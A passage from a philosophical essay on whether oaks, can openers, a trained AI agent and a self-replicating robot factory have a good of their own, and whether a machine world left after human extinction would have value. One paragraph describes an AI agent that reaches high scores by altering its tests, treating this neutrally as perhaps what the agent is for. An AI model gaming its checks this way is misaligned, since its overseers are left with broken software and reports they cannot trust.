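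Philosophers have proposed several theories of what gives a thing without a mind a good of its own. We can compare them by applying each one to the same four things, none of which feels anything:

- an oak;
- a can opener;
- an AI agent that a company has trained to fix faults in its customers' software;
- a robot factory that mines its own materials, generates its own power, repairs itself and builds copies of itself.

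Biocentrists want a theory on which oaks have a good of their own, and nearly all of them want it to exclude can openers. The agent and the factory are more like the machines in a world left to non-conscious AI than can openers are.

### Why biocentrists need a theory of goals

A biocentrist who says that rain is good for an oak has to explain what makes this true. The oak does not want rain. If rain were good only because foresters want healthy oaks, it would be good for the foresters, not the oak. Without an explanation, we could just as well say that drought is good for oaks, or agree with Singer that all such talk is metaphorical.

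Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, sets out the usual explanation of how plants can have a good of their own. Living things have goals, chiefly to maintain and reproduce themselves, and their parts have functions that serve those goals. Rain is good for an oak because it helps the roots and leaves perform their functions.

This requires goals that exist without a mind to set them. People who believed God designed the oak could say its goals were God's. Biologists since Darwin have explained the oak without a designer, so it can seem that its roots are no longer *for* anything. They move water up the trunk, but a river also has effects, and nobody thinks it has goals.

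### Goals from a history of selection

The etiological account finds the oak's goals in natural selection itself. It goes back to the philosopher Larry Wright, who proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is an effect that explains why the thing is there. McShane (2019), in *Against etiological function accounts of interests*, describes how biocentrists took up this idea. For an oak, it works like this:

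1. An oak's roots take up water.
2. Trees whose roots did this well left more descendants than others, which is part of the reason why today's oaks have roots.
3. So taking up water is the function of the roots, and roots that can't do it are malfunctioning.
4. Natural selection favoured the oak's parts because they helped its ancestors to survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction are ends of the whole tree.
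5. Whatever promotes an oak's ends is good for it, and whatever frustrates them is bad for it.

The second step separates functions from mere effects. Dunnington's review of John Basl's book *The Death of the Ethic of Life* gives the example of a heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Animals would still have hearts if hearts were silent, but not if hearts didn't pump, so only pumping is a function.

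None of the five steps mentions anybody's wishes, so Varner could use the account to say what plants need. But Wright meant his theory to cover artefacts too. For example, the second hand of a watch is there because it makes seconds easier to read. Varner excluded artefacts by counting only natural selection. Moosavi objects that Varner never explains why natural selection should give a thing a good of its own if selection by an engineer does not.

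### Organisms that people design

The philosophers John Basl and Ronald Sandler pressed this objection by considering synthetic organisms, which are both alive and designed. McShane illustrates the problem with two plants that have the same structure and behavior, although one evolved and engineers designed the other. If someone treads on both plants and destroys the vessels that carry their water, they wilt in the same way, but Varner can say only that she has harmed the evolved plant and has to deny that she has harmed the designed one.

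Sune Holm, another philosopher who writes about synthetic biology, imagined an organism called Arto, which its makers designed only to sustain itself and reproduce. Holm thought that Arto must have interests, so he gave up the etiological account. Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, replied that Holm needed to give up only Varner's restriction to natural selection, because design is a kind of selection too. Arto's makers gave it a membrane because the membrane filters, so filtering is the membrane's function, and Arto can have a good of its own.

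On this account, a can opener also has a good of its own, because its maker chose its parts for what they do. Basl and Sandler looked for a relevant difference between organisms and artefacts, found none, and concluded that most artefacts have a good of their own in the same sense as oaks. A biocentrist who replies that only organisms are alive must explain why being alive matters. The usual explanation is that living things are goal-directed, but can openers are also goal-directed on this account.

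Basl also accepts that a thing with no selection history has no good of its own. Suppose a man throws some gears over his shoulder, and by chance they land as a working clock. Basl says the object is not for telling the time, so leaving it unwound does not frustrate any purpose. The same goes for an oak that came together by chance in a swamp. It could grow leaves and drop acorns like its neighbours, but salting the ground around it would not be bad for it. This is as hard to believe as Varner's conclusion about the designed plant.

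### Selection history as a guide to what is good

McShane rejects both versions of the etiological account because they base what is good for a thing now on the past. She imagines a plant that evolved in a warm, moist climate, where the pores in its leaves kept it cool by releasing a lot of water. If the climate turns cool and dry, the pores may kill the plant by doing what natural selection favoured them for. A random mutation could save it by making the pores release less water, but no ancestor had this trait, so selection cannot have made it one of the plant's ends.

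Designers' intentions are no better a guide to what is good for a machine. McShane describes a car whose designer included a button to make it explode. Exploding would fulfil the designer's intention, but it would be bad for the car, if anything can be.

Basl can reply that a part may have several functions at different levels. The pores evolved to release water, to release an amount that suits the surroundings, and to help the plant survive. If the plant dries out, its pores have performed the first function but failed at the other two. McShane answers that, even on this view, new behaviour cannot be good for a plant. The mutation that saves its life would not count as good for it, because natural selection never favoured what the mutated pores do. She also doubts that reproduction is part of an individual's good. A plant that responds to drought by putting all its energy into seeds may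 leave more offspring but die sooner, which looks more like a sacrifice than a benefit.

These are serious problems for the account's last two steps, from functions to ends and from ends to a good. Selection may explain why oaks have roots without establishing what is good for an oak.

### Basl's dilemma

Basl, in *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019), nevertheless thinks that the etiological account is the best one available to biocentrists, and he uses it to argue against them. They face a dilemma:

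- Without the etiological account, biocentrists cannot explain how a thing without a mind has a good of its own, so they have no reason to think that plants count morally.
- With it, they can explain this for plants, but then artefacts have a good of their own too. If having one is enough to count morally, so do can openers and computers.

Dunnington adds that the biocentrist cannot easily dismiss design as the wrong kind of selection. If design gave things no ends, plants designed by God would have none. Yet people have usually thought that a designer makes purposes more evident.

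Basl accepts that oaks and can openers have a good of their own but denies that this is enough for either to count morally. He defends this denial with a version of the last man case in which the last woman on Earth decides whether to shut down or destroy her remaining artefacts before she dies. Basl thinks she has no obligation to spare them. If their good gives her no reason to spare them, then an oak's good, which is of the same kind, gives nobody a reason to spare the oak.

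A biocentrist could reverse this argument, starting from the conviction that the last man wrongs the trees and concluding that the last woman slightly wrongs her can opener. Basl relies on most people being more certain that the can opener isn't wronged than that the trees are. They probably are, but their certainty about can openers may have nothing to do with whether having a good of one's own matters. Moosavi points out that the last woman may have no obligation to her artefacts because they have no good of their own. If so, her case has no bearing on whether the last man wrongs the trees.

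Moosavi also finds that Basl has not explained why an artefact's good should never matter. In 2014 Basl argued that we can ignore machines' interests because we already tend to use machines as their designers intended, and because the interests of beings with minds always take priority. Even if this argument works in everyday life, it gives no reason to ignore machines' interests in the machine world, where nobody uses the machines and no being with a mind has interests that could take priority.

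A biocentrist who accepted Basl's result could still live much as she does now. On a graded view like Attfield's, a can opener could count for so little that any human convenience outweighs it, and the machine world would still be better than the barren one. But this view also implies that a warehouse of can openers on a lifeless planet would be better than bare rock, and that a larger warehouse might be better still. Someone who finds this absurd has to reject the etiological account, separate having a good of one's own from moral considerability as Basl does, or find a relevant difference between a can opener and an oak.

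Dunnington suggests that biocentrists could also base plants' importance on something other than welfare or, if they believe in God, on the idea that God chose plants for a purpose. The second suggestion would exclude machines only if God had no purposes for them, and it is not obvious how anyone could know that.

### Goals borrowed from makers

Most biocentrists would say that a can opener has goals only because people want to open cans. Taylor left the question about machines open in 1981 but took this position in his 1986 book, where he called a machine's goals "derivative" and a living thing's goals "original". A more recent paper, *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, similarly describes organisms' goals, such as staying alive, as originating internally.

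Basl and Sandler replied that Taylor had not made clear what "derivative" means or why it matters. If it means that someone made the thing to use it, then it also applies to sheep bred for wool, and a broken leg is still bad for them. If it means that we need to mention someone else's intentions to explain the thing's goals, then it also applies to a pianist whose parents steered her towards music from birth. Her wish to play is still her own even though it came from her parents, and her life goes better if she plays.

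The pianist and the sheep have minds, so their cases do not show whether a mindless can opener has a good of its own. Arto is a better example because it also has no mind but would die without its nutrients. Biocentrists who say this would be bad for Arto cannot deny that the can opener has a good of its own merely because someone made it.

Moosavi thinks that Taylor was right but needed a different theory of functions. She denies that a causal history can produce a good by itself. In an example from the philosopher Mark Bedau, a stick floating down a river brushes against a rock, and the backwash it creates pins it there. The stick stays because it creates the backwash, yet nobody thinks that it aims to create the backwash or benefits from staying. Bedau also argues that some clay crystals copy themselves and meet the conditions for natural selection, which would give them ends on the etiological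 account.

On Moosavi's preferred theory, we can say that something has a function only if we already take its working to be good for someone or something. Her argument about organisms then runs roughly as follows:

1. The parts of living things have functions.
2. A part has a function only if something with a good of its own benefits when the part works.
3. Some of these functions do not depend on any benefit to something outside the organism.
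4. So the organism itself benefits, and it has a good of its own.

The third step fails for artefacts. A car carries people, makes noise and pollutes the air, but we call transport its function because that is what people want from it. Moosavi argues that without some connection to human purposes, the car would still move, but it would not be *supposed* to do anything. On this theory, McShane's designed plant and Arto have a good of their own, because their parts keep them alive whatever their makers wanted. An organ such as the heart does not, because it works for the benefit of the animal.

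This is the best explanation so far of the difference between the oak and the can opener, but it relies on a theory of functions that Moosavi grants many philosophers of biology reject, because they want to explain functions without mentioning value. She also says her argument only brings out commitments we may already have and cannot be used to discover which things have interests.

That limitation matters for the robot factory. Suppose that a hundred years after the last human dies, one of the factory's arms patches a leak in the roof. If keeping the rain out is the arm's function, something must benefit, and the factory is the only candidate. But someone who is sure that the factory can't benefit will say that the arm patches the roof without having a function. Moosavi's theory gives us no way to decide whether it has one.

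### Things that keep themselves going

Other philosophers base an organism's good on what it does now, regardless of its history. Holm proposed that a thing has interests if it maintains itself by acting on its surroundings in ways that preserve some of the conditions for its existence. On this view, whatever helps it do this is good for it. In *Teleology and biocentrism* (2017), Holm later criticized Basl and Sandler for relying on selection and examined this kind of theory as a way for biocentrists to exclude artefacts.

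The theory handles several of the hard cases well. Arto maintains itself, and so does an oak that came together by chance. McShane's plant benefits from the new mutation because the mutation helps it stay alive. The can opener does nothing to stop itself from rusting, so it has no interests.

But a candle flame also maintains itself, because its heat melts the wax that feeds it and draws in fresh air. A hurricane does the same by drawing up warm, moist air from the sea. Holm accepts that such things may have interests but says those interests need not matter morally. Basl sees this as a reason to prefer his own theory, since hurricanes seem to him clearly to lack functions or goals. But his theory implies that can openers have interests, so both theories can be criticized for attributing interests too widely.

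Some supporters of the self-maintenance theory also require a system to have distinct parts that each help keep the whole in existence. Moosavi reports a counterexample from the philosopher Justin Garson, who argues that panic disorder meets this condition. A panic attack makes a woman watch her body anxiously for signs of another and avoid the places where she could learn that she is safe. Both effects help the disorder persist, but few would say that it has a good of its own. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, makes a similar objection to theories based on autopoiesis, or self-production. Autocatalysis, in which the products of a chemical reaction speed up the reaction, meets the defining conditions of autopoiesis without being alive.

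Bruckner (2025), in *Welfare Subjects and Autopoiesis*, holds that a thing has a good of its own if it sustains and renews itself in ways that adapt to its circumstances, so persistence alone is not enough. Bean plants grow thicker stems in windy places. A Venus flytrap closes only if something trips two triggers within twenty seconds, which saves it from wasting energy on false alarms. When hornworm caterpillars eat wild tobacco, the plant releases chemicals that attract insects that eat the caterpillars' eggs and larvae. Bruckner thinks that a plant's responses make some things matter to it and leave others, such as a chipmunk running past, as background noise.

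A flame does very little of this, so Bruckner's version has a better chance of excluding flames and hurricanes. It also excludes car engines, which cannot change their own oil. But Bruckner acknowledges that it includes some machines. He imagines a self-driving car called Tessler that recharges itself, changes its own brake fluid and drives to a service station when it cannot repair a part. He argues that if all humans died and left thousands of Tesslers behind, driving off a cliff would still be bad for a Tessler, even though nobody would need it for transport.

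Bruckner does not conclude that people owe much to Tesslers. He doubts that every good gives others a reason to promote it. If he were the last person left, he says, he might have no reason not to cover his firewood with paintings. He adds that even if every good does give others such a reason, the reasons that come from plants and machines could be extremely weak. For this he borrows Bradford's view that goods nobody experiences have very little value.

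McShane raises a more basic objection to all these theories, which is that nobody has explained why a thing must maintain itself before it can be harmed. We do not think that people who depend entirely on others are harder to harm, and we often think they are easier to harm. Requiring self-maintenance conveniently separates oaks from can openers, but defenders of the requirement still have to justify it.

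### The AI agent and the robot factory

The theories mostly agree about the oak and the can opener but disagree about the two more advanced machines:

| What gives a thing a good of its own | Oak | Can opener | AI agent | Robot factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection only (Varner) | Yes | No | No | No, unless its lineage evolves |
| Any selection, including design (Basl) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
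| Functions that benefit the thing itself (Moosavi) | Yes | No | Probably not | Unclear |
| Self-maintenance (Holm, Bruckner) | Yes | No | Only if it keeps itself running | Yes |

The factory does more to keep itself in existence than an ordinary AI agent does, although the agent may be far more intelligent. The agent writes and tests software, but people pay for its electricity and replace its broken hardware, so it does no more to maintain itself than the can opener does. The agents of the machine world would be different, because they would run the power stations and build the replacement parts.

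It is hard to say which thing in a machine world maintains itself. That thing could be a single running copy of a program, the stored numbers from which anyone can start a new copy, or the whole network of machines that keeps the copies running. Deleting one copy would end the first, do nothing to the second and barely affect the third. Forests raise a milder version of this problem because some trees share a root system, but we can usually tell one oak from another. A self-maintenance theory may therefore imply that the machine world contains one or a few enormous individuals with a good of their own, instead of billions.

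None of this depends on whether the agent has beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would count them in the agent's favour, but an oak has neither.

### Whether training is a kind of selection

Engineers train an AI agent by setting it tasks, scoring the results and adjusting the numbers that control its behaviour so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Unlike natural selection, which needs a population whose members vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they reproduce, training usually adjusts one system over and over. But the agent ends up with its particular settings because those settings led to high scores, which fits Wright's formula well.

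Basl does not require the ingredients of natural selection for artefacts to have goals. He says designers can create goals by setting up processes that mimic natural selection, such as breeding and computer simulations. He adds that no one has yet worked out a good theory of selection for artefacts. By his standard, training an AI very probably counts as such a process.

It is less clear which goals training creates. Suppose the company scores its agent by whether the repaired software passes a set of tests, and the agent learns to get high scores by altering the tests. The company wanted working software, but training strengthened the behaviour of getting the tests to pass. Altering the tests is a malfunction if the designers' intentions determine the agent's goals. But if the training process determines them, the agent is doing what it is for, and tests that were harder to alter would be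 bad for it.

A can opener rarely raises this difficulty, because its maker usually chooses each part for the job it ends up doing. With trained systems, the designers choose the scoring method, and training then selects the system's internal workings by their effect on the score. A defender of the etiological account has to decide which kind of selection takes priority, and it is hard to see what could guide that decision except a prior view about what is good for the agent.

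### Purposes after the designers are gone

Once the last customer has died, the software agent has nobody left to help. On Basl's theory its ends stay the same, because the history that produced it has not changed. If its end was to fix software for customers, things will go badly for it as long as it exists. A machine world with millions of such agents would be full of frustrated ends. Someone who counted those frustrations as bad might have to rank the machine world below the barren world, where nothing has ends to frustrate.

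Moosavi's theory seems to have a less gloomy result. The agent's functions depended on the people who benefited from them, so without those people there may no longer be anything the agent is supposed to do. Nothing would then be good or bad for it, just as nothing is good or bad for a rock. On self-maintenance theories, the agent's good doesn't depend on its customers. If the agent keeps itself running, a power cut is bad for it whether or not it ever fixes more software.

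The robot factory could acquire new ends in a way that no single agent could. Suppose people built it to make cars, and it keeps copying itself after they die. Copying errors leave some factories without part of the assembly line, so they stop making cars and use the steel to build more factories. After a few thousand generations, factories of this kind have taken over the planet, and the few car parts they still make are leftovers of an old design, like the remnants of leg bones in a whale.

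Ordinary natural selection has now shaped the factories. Their solar panels are a certain thickness because thinner ones broke in storms and thicker ones used up material that could have gone into copies. No person intended this. Varner's theory would therefore include the first factory's descendants, even though it excluded the first factory. Taylor's objection to machines also no longer applies to the later factories, since nobody's purpose explains why they behave as they do.

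If God or an alien had made the first living cell, we would still think drought is bad for oaks, so it is hard to see why the factories should lack a good of their own just because they owe everything to the human engineers who built the first one.

### What would settle the question

More facts about plants or machines would probably not settle the disagreement, since Varner, Basl and Bruckner could agree about everything an oak does and still disagree about why drought is bad for it. McShane thinks philosophers first need a better understanding of harm. Snapping a can opener or a sapling in half damages it. A biocentrist believes that only the sapling is also harmed, and she needs to explain how being harmed differs from being damaged.

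These examples limit how a biocentrist can explain why a plant has a good of its own. If a designed plant can be harmed, a thing can have a good without having evolved. If farmers can harm sheep that they bred for wool, a thing made for a purpose can have one too. Merely persisting is not enough if a hurricane cannot be harmed. Nor does a thing have to be independent of others if a helpless patient can be harmed. Requiring experience would fit many of these cases, but a biocentrist would then have to deny that an oak has a good of its own.

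Bruckner's adaptive self-maintenance fares better against this list than its rivals, although he needs to explain why it matters as well as where it occurs. If he can, the factory has a good of its own, and so do those inhabitants of a machine world that repair and rebuild themselves in response to their surroundings, but machines that only keep computing until they wear out do not.

A biocentrist could deny that self-repairing factories have a good of their own if she found a feature that they lack but oaks and designed plants have. The feature might be that an oak's cells continually rebuild its tissues at every scale down to the molecular, while a factory replaces whole panels and motors. She would then have to explain why the size of the replaced parts affects whether something can be harmed, and what she would say about a factory that rebuilt itself molecule by molecule. If she could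 not find such a feature, she could still prefer the oak wood to the factories for its history and wildness, but she could not justify that preference by claiming that only the oaks have a good of their own.

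## Whether natural origin and wildness carry the value

A biocentrist who cannot find a relevant difference between oaks and self-repairing factories can still value the oak wood for its past. Nobody designed it, and it descends from earlier woods that nobody designed either. If this history is why an unseen forest has value, a machine that people built lacks the relevant history, however well it maintains itself.

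### A perfect copy of a forest

The best-known argument that origins matter comes from Elliot, in *Faking Nature* (1982). He imagines a company that wants to clear coastal dunes to mine rutile, a titanium ore, and promises to restore the dunes afterwards. He uses the term "restoration thesis" for the claim that the restoration would fully make up for the destruction. Real restorations are usually poor, but Elliot supposes for the sake of argument that even a close inspection would reveal no difference between the restored dunes and the originals.

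Elliot still thinks something would be missing. If you were given a Vermeer for your birthday and then learned that it was an exact replica of a lost original, you would be disappointed, even if no expert could tell the two apart. In another example, the owner of a beautiful carving stops treasuring it when she learns that its maker killed someone for the bone, though it looks the same. An engineer might object that two exactly similar landscapes must be equally valuable, as Moore's view of intrinsic value implies. Elliot replies that this begs the question, because it assumes that a landscape's past cannot affect its value.

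Elliot values wilderness for its "causal continuity with the past". A fence around a national park leaves that continuity intact, but mining breaks it and replanting cannot restore it. He thinks that even a forest that grows back by itself after a devastation is slightly less valuable than the original. He had long admired a stand of mountain ash, but he thought less of it after discovering that foresters had planted it to replace a burnt forest.

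Elliot does not claim that everything natural is good, since diseases are natural too. He also allows that artificially enriching an utterly barren landscape may be good. Light (2009) reports in *Contrefaire l'art ou contrefaire la nature* that Elliot, in a later book, described natural origin as something that multiplies or intensifies value but is not a value in itself.

The barren world is as natural as any place could be. If natural origin alone made an unseen place valuable, bare rock would have as much of this value as a forest, so natural origin cannot explain why the forest is better. At most, it adds to value the forest has for some other reason, such as its complexity. Machines would lack this added value, but they might still have value for that other reason.

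### Katz on artefacts

Katz (1993), in *Artefacts and Functions*, draws a much sharper line between artefacts and natural things. An artefact exists because someone had a purpose for it, whereas a mountain or a wild deer exists independently of anyone's plans. Katz concludes that artefacts have value only as means to human ends, while natural things can be ends in themselves. He counts rivers, soils and canyons as natural, and farm animals and plantation trees as artefacts. On his view, a forest that people design remains an artefact even if their only aim was to copy nature and it later develops by the same evolutionary principles as a wild one. Katz (1992) writes in *The Call of the Wild* that nature has value to the extent that it avoids modification by human technology.

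On this theory, the machine world seems worse than the barren one. Its machines have no value once they have no people to serve, and they occupy ground that would otherwise have stayed wild.

However, Katz's reason for denying machines any other value is weak. He admits that a baby may result from its parents' intentions and purposes, but he hesitates to call it an artefact. A couple might have a child so that someone will take over the farm, and the child would still not be merely a means to that end. So a thing can exist because of a human purpose without depending on that purpose for its value. Katz could answer that children grow up and stop following their parents' plans, but then he would have to consider whether a machine could do the same.

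Hettinger (2008), in *Nature Restoration as a Paradigm for the Human Relationship with Nature*, points out another awkward consequence of Katz's view. If restoring a shore only makes it more of an artefact, Katz can support cleaning up an oil spill for people's sake but not for the shore's. Hettinger also quotes Katz comparing respect for nature to respect for a work of art, which we show by learning about it and leaving it alone. Respecting art in this way is hard to reconcile with the claim that artefacts matter only as means.

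In *Understanding Moral Limits in the Duality of Artifacts and Nature*, a reply to Hettinger and another critic, Katz (2002) keeps the division between artefacts and natural things but arranges them along a spectrum, so something might be able to move from one end towards the other.

### Damaged places that become wild again

Light thinks that Elliot's comparison with forgery fits companies that promise to restore a place as an excuse for wrecking it, but that people who repair old damage are more like conservators restoring a real painting. Light also asks what would be wrong with felling the replanted mountain ash and planting it again if it lacks an original forest's value. According to Light, Elliot answers that natural value can return with time, but does not make clear whether that time starts at the damage or at the restoration.

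Time alone cannot bring wildness back. Imagine two valleys that people replanted a thousand years ago. In one, foresters have replaced each dead tree with another of the same kind in the same spot. In the other, storms, seeds and fungi have determined what grows where. Only the second valley has become wild, although both have had a thousand years to do so.

Hettinger's distinction between influence and control explains the difference. People are changing the climate everywhere, but they neither intend nor control what happens to nature as a result, so he denies that they are turning the Earth into a world of their own making. Preston (2008), in *Synthetic Biology*, quotes a definition by Hettinger and Bill Throop on which a thing can be wild in some aspects even if people have humanized others. A place that people planted can therefore be wild in how it works now.

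Without people, many places on Earth could become wild again. Hettinger quotes Taylor's prediction that forests, lakes and oceans would slowly recover after human extinction, and that even plastic and radioactive waste might eventually stop doing harm. Wheat fields would turn into woods, and it would be odd to call those woods artefacts a million years later because farmers had once ploughed the ground.

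Other critics of Katz focus more on how restorers should behave. King (2019), in *On the Ethical Significance of Ecological Restoration*, regards restoration as collaboration with the rest of nature. Ladkin thinks restoration can avoid domination if, among other things, people commit to learning from the land and take account of its own "projects". These proposals concern what living people do, so they have little bearing on a world without people.

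### Preston and Sandler on organisms that people make

Evolutionary history is a more promising source of value than natural origin in general, because the mindless living world has it and bare rock does not. Preston uses it to distinguish kinds of biotechnology. Breeders and genetic engineers modify an organism that can already survive. Even a tobacco plant made to glow with firefly genes has an unbroken line of viable ancestors going back about 3.6 billion years. Synthetic biologists, however, hope to assemble whole genomes from standard pieces of DNA without starting from an existing genome.

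Preston argues that organisms of this kind would have no such line of ancestors. People who value evolutionary history therefore have a reason to object to these organisms that does not apply to the tobacco plant. He concedes that this argument works only for people who value that history.

A data centre fails Preston's test too, since it doesn't descend from any organism. But the test may be too strict. The plants on Scherer's imaginary planet Flora share no ancestors with ours, but someone who loves wild forests would probably value them no less, because they have a long evolutionary history of their own. If a synthetic bacterium escaped from a laboratory and its descendants evolved for a billion years, they would have one too, despite the initial break in descent.

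Sandler (2012), in *Is artefactualness a value-relevant property of living things?*, raises the general question of whether being an artefact affects a living thing's intrinsic value. People often regard artefacts as mere things and living beings as valuable in themselves, sometimes because living beings are natural. A living thing that somebody made is both an artefact and a living being, so these two views conflict.

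Being an artefact could cancel the value that a living thing would otherwise have. This is hard to believe about McShane's designed plant, which wilts just as its evolved twin does when somebody treads on it. Or the plant could merely lack the additional value of a natural history. That is more plausible, and an ecocentrist could reasonably value the designed plant less than its twin for this reason, but she could still value it more than a rock.

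### Paintings that nobody will see

Katz's theory also conflicts with Stanley Benn's judgement that if everyone were certain to die next Christmas Day, the loss of outstanding works of art would be a further cause for regret. In the passage that Lamb quotes, Benn also dooms "such other persons as there may be", which rules out aliens who might later see the art. Benn was explicitly defending human chauvinism, according to Mannison, so he had no special interest in finding value outside human life. But he admitted he could not prove that people care about art for any reason except the pleasure it gives.

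If Benn is right, a thing can be worth having when nobody will ever see it, even if a person made it and it was never alive. We can combine his case with Elliot's by supposing that either a real Vermeer or a perfect replica, but not both, can survive in a sealed vault after everyone is dead. Anyone who prefers the Vermeer thinks it is more valuable because Vermeer painted it. So the comparison with art supports Elliot's claim that origins matter but does not suggest that a human origin makes things worse. Elliot partly accepts this, since he says that people may value a city or a dam for the human achievement it represents.

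Most machines, though, are not much like a Vermeer. Elliot thinks part of the painting's value comes from Vermeer's intentions and the stage he had reached in his artistic development. Vermeer also made it for people to look at. Engineers design a cooling pump to move water, and few of us would feel additional regret if one more pump perished on Christmas Day. The case for this kind of value is stronger for machines that preserve human proofs and music, or whose design is itself a great achievement.

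### Robots made of frog cells

In *Consider the Xenobot*, Joshua Gellers and Magdalena Hoły-Łuczaj look for a machine that even strict environmental ethicists would have to take into account. They choose xenobots, tiny robots made of living cells. A computer generates designs and improves them based on how well they perform a task. Researchers then build the best ones from the stem cells of African clawed frog embryos. Xenobots can move through water, heal after damage and act in groups, and a later version can copy itself.

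Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj suggest that a strict ethicist would require an individual to be alive, to pursue biological goals and to have come into existence without human intervention. Xenobots arguably meet all of these conditions except the last. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj think that environmental ethics should drop that condition, partly because human activity has mixed nature and technology so thoroughly that nobody can treat them as separate. They conclude that it is wrong, without a good reason, to stop a xenobot from moving or copying itself.

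Nature and technology mix, so many things are only partly natural. Naturalness may still matter to value, because some things can be much more natural than others. Xenobots are also an easier case than other machines because their cells come from frogs, which gives them the unbroken line of viable ancestors that Preston looks for. Someone could accept xenobots as peculiar relatives of frogs and still see no reason to care about silicon machines.

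Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj also appeal to a wider criterion from a 1980 article by Hunt, that existing is enough to count morally. This covers rocks as well as every machine, so it gives no reason to prefer the machine world to the barren one. In earlier work, Hoły-Łuczaj argued that artefacts count morally because humans can affect them, but she limited this to physical artefacts. On that view, the machine world's software would not count, and its hardware might not either, since there would be no humans to affect it.

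### The machine world at two dates

Since places can become wild, our judgment of machines may depend on when we consider them. On the day the last person dies, every machine in the machine world was either designed or trained by people, or built by other machines on people's instructions. Ten million years later, the machines still feel nothing, but they have changed in ways that nobody planned. Copying errors have accumulated until none of the original software survives intact, and the kinds of machine that copied themselves badly have disappeared. Some kinds are now found only on coasts, where they cool themselves with seawater, while others strip metal from broken solar collectors in the deserts.

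Whether these machines are wild depends on what wildness requires:

| What wildness might require | The day humans vanish | Ten million years later |
|---|---|---|
| People had no part in its origin | No | No |
| People do not control it now | Yes | Yes |
| Unplanned events explain most of its present features | No | Yes |

The second requirement is too weak by itself, because every car park would count as wild once humans were gone. The first is very strict, and Katz seems to accept it when he says that a designed forest remains an artefact however it develops. But part of his case does not apply to the later machines. He writes that "Human artefacts do not evolve", and that we speak in metaphors when we say that one computer evolved from another. This is true on the day humans vanish, since engineers have redesigned each model. After ten million years, however, the machines have evolved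 by copying, variation and selection. Katz could insist that real evolution occurs only in biological systems, but then he would be excluding the machines by definition.

Dingoes descend from domesticated dogs that people brought to Australia thousands of years ago, and they now hunt and breed without human help. Most of us would call them wild. If dingoes could become wild in a few thousand years, machines might become wild in ten million.

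One could object that the dingo returned to an earlier condition. Its domesticated ancestors were a brief interruption in a very long line of wild animals, whereas the machines have no wild ancestors. But it is unclear why this difference should prevent the machines from being wild, since the first living things on Earth had no wild ancestors either.

It matters that nobody planned the changes. Suppose the machines had spent ten million years carrying out their own detailed plan. Their world would be free of human control, but it would resemble an enormous, well-kept garden. If only human control makes a place less wild, this garden would count as wild, which seems too generous. Non-human purposes do not always make a place less wild, though. Beavers dam streams to suit themselves, and a beaver pond is as wild as any other. But beavers alter only part of a valley, while these machines would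 manage the whole planet.

### Descent from human culture

A defender of the machines might say that they already have a natural history on the day humans vanish, so they do not have to wait ten million years for one. Humans evolved, developed languages and sciences, and used them to build machines, many of which learned from human writing. Sutton treats all this as one continuous process in his history of the universe, in which life gives rise to designed minds.

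Preston traces the difficulty with this idea to an 1874 essay by John Stuart Mill. In one sense, everything people do is natural, because humans have a natural origin and cannot break natural laws. In another sense, anything people make on purpose is unnatural. The machines have a natural history in the first sense, but so does every other artifact. In the second sense, they have no natural history when the last person dies.

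Some parts of culture do not fit neatly into either description. Nobody planned the irregular verbs of English, and many old streets follow paths that people wore by walking. An AI system that learns from human writing inherits a great deal that nobody designed, although engineers choose what it learns from and which behaviour to reward. Descent from culture therefore gives the machines a real and partly unplanned history. That history is mostly human, so valuing the machines for it is more like valuing a ruined abbey than a rainforest.

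This suggests that the machine world could lose one kind of historical value as it gains another. On the day humans vanish, the machines may preserve much of human culture, but people have shaped almost everything about them. Ten million years later they may be wild, but they may also have lost all of that culture. In between, perhaps after fifty thousand years, they could have garbled most of what people left them and developed little that is new. Someone who valued the machines only for their history might think their world was least valuable then.

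### Worlds that differ only in their past

Elliot's examples nearly always include somebody who gets less than he wants. In one, a birthday present disappoints its owner. In another, John, who loves wilderness, walks through a forest without knowing that it is a restored strip mine. Elliot says that John has been short-changed even if he never finds out. Elliot may be right, but part of the explanation is that John wanted an original forest, and there is nobody like John in the machine world.

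To find out whether origins matter even when they disappoint nobody, we can compare worlds that contain no observers and are exactly alike now but have different pasts:

- One mindless living world evolved over billions of years. A designer assembled the other last week, copying the first down to the last leaf, and then died.
- One machine world is the result of ten million years of unplanned change. A designer built an exact copy of it last week and then died.

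Someone who sees no difference in value within either pair cares only about present features. She has to compare forests with machines on those features, and cannot count the machines' human origin against them.

Someone who prefers the evolved forest to its copy thinks history matters. If she also prefers the older machine world to its copy for the same reason, she accepts that machines can acquire at least some of the value that wild nature has. She might instead be indifferent between the two machine worlds. On Elliot's later view, this would make sense if the machines had no value for their history to multiply, but she would need a reason other than their origin to think they had none.

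Comparing the week-old forest with bare rock would test Katz's stronger claim that artefacts have value only as means to human ends. The copied forest is an artefact with no evolutionary past, and nobody is left to use it. If it is still better than bare rock, then an unseen thing can have value without a natural origin, and Katz cannot deny that the machines have value merely because people made them.

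## How much a machine world's value could make up for

If the machine world has some intrinsic value, perhaps because of its history or because its inhabitants have a good of their own, then it would be better than the barren world. But it contains no people or animals, so anyone who recommends it as a replacement for our world must also show that its value would make up for losing them.

### From better than rock to good enough

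At most, the last man case supports the claims that an Earth with living things on it is better than a dead one, and that people should not destroy living things without a good reason. Neither claim implies that an Earth without people or animals would be good enough to replace ours. Ten pounds is better than nothing for a woman who has lost her savings, but it does not replace them.

As Lamb observed, we can also condemn the last man without weighing nature against human benefits, so we cannot learn from the case how many trees are worth a meal, let alone a life.

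The prohibition concerns things that already exist. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns discusses the philosopher Johann Frick's observation that people can cherish and protect something without wanting more things like it. We can value the Great Sphinx of Giza, for example, without wanting a second one. She adds that a forest is different, since it lasts only if new trees replace the old ones. Someone who valued an existing machine civilization might therefore have a reason to let it keep replacing its worn-out machines. But the last man's duty not to burn the forest does not include a duty to plant another, and it gives nobody a reason to build a machine civilization where none exists.

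The comparison could provide such a reason. If everyone were about to die anyway and we could leave behind only machines or rock, people who think we should bring about the better outcome would leave the machines. Lavazza and Vilaça had this kind of emergency in mind. A choice between machines and people is very different, because the people already exist and the prohibition protects them too.

### Moore on how much unseen beauty is worth

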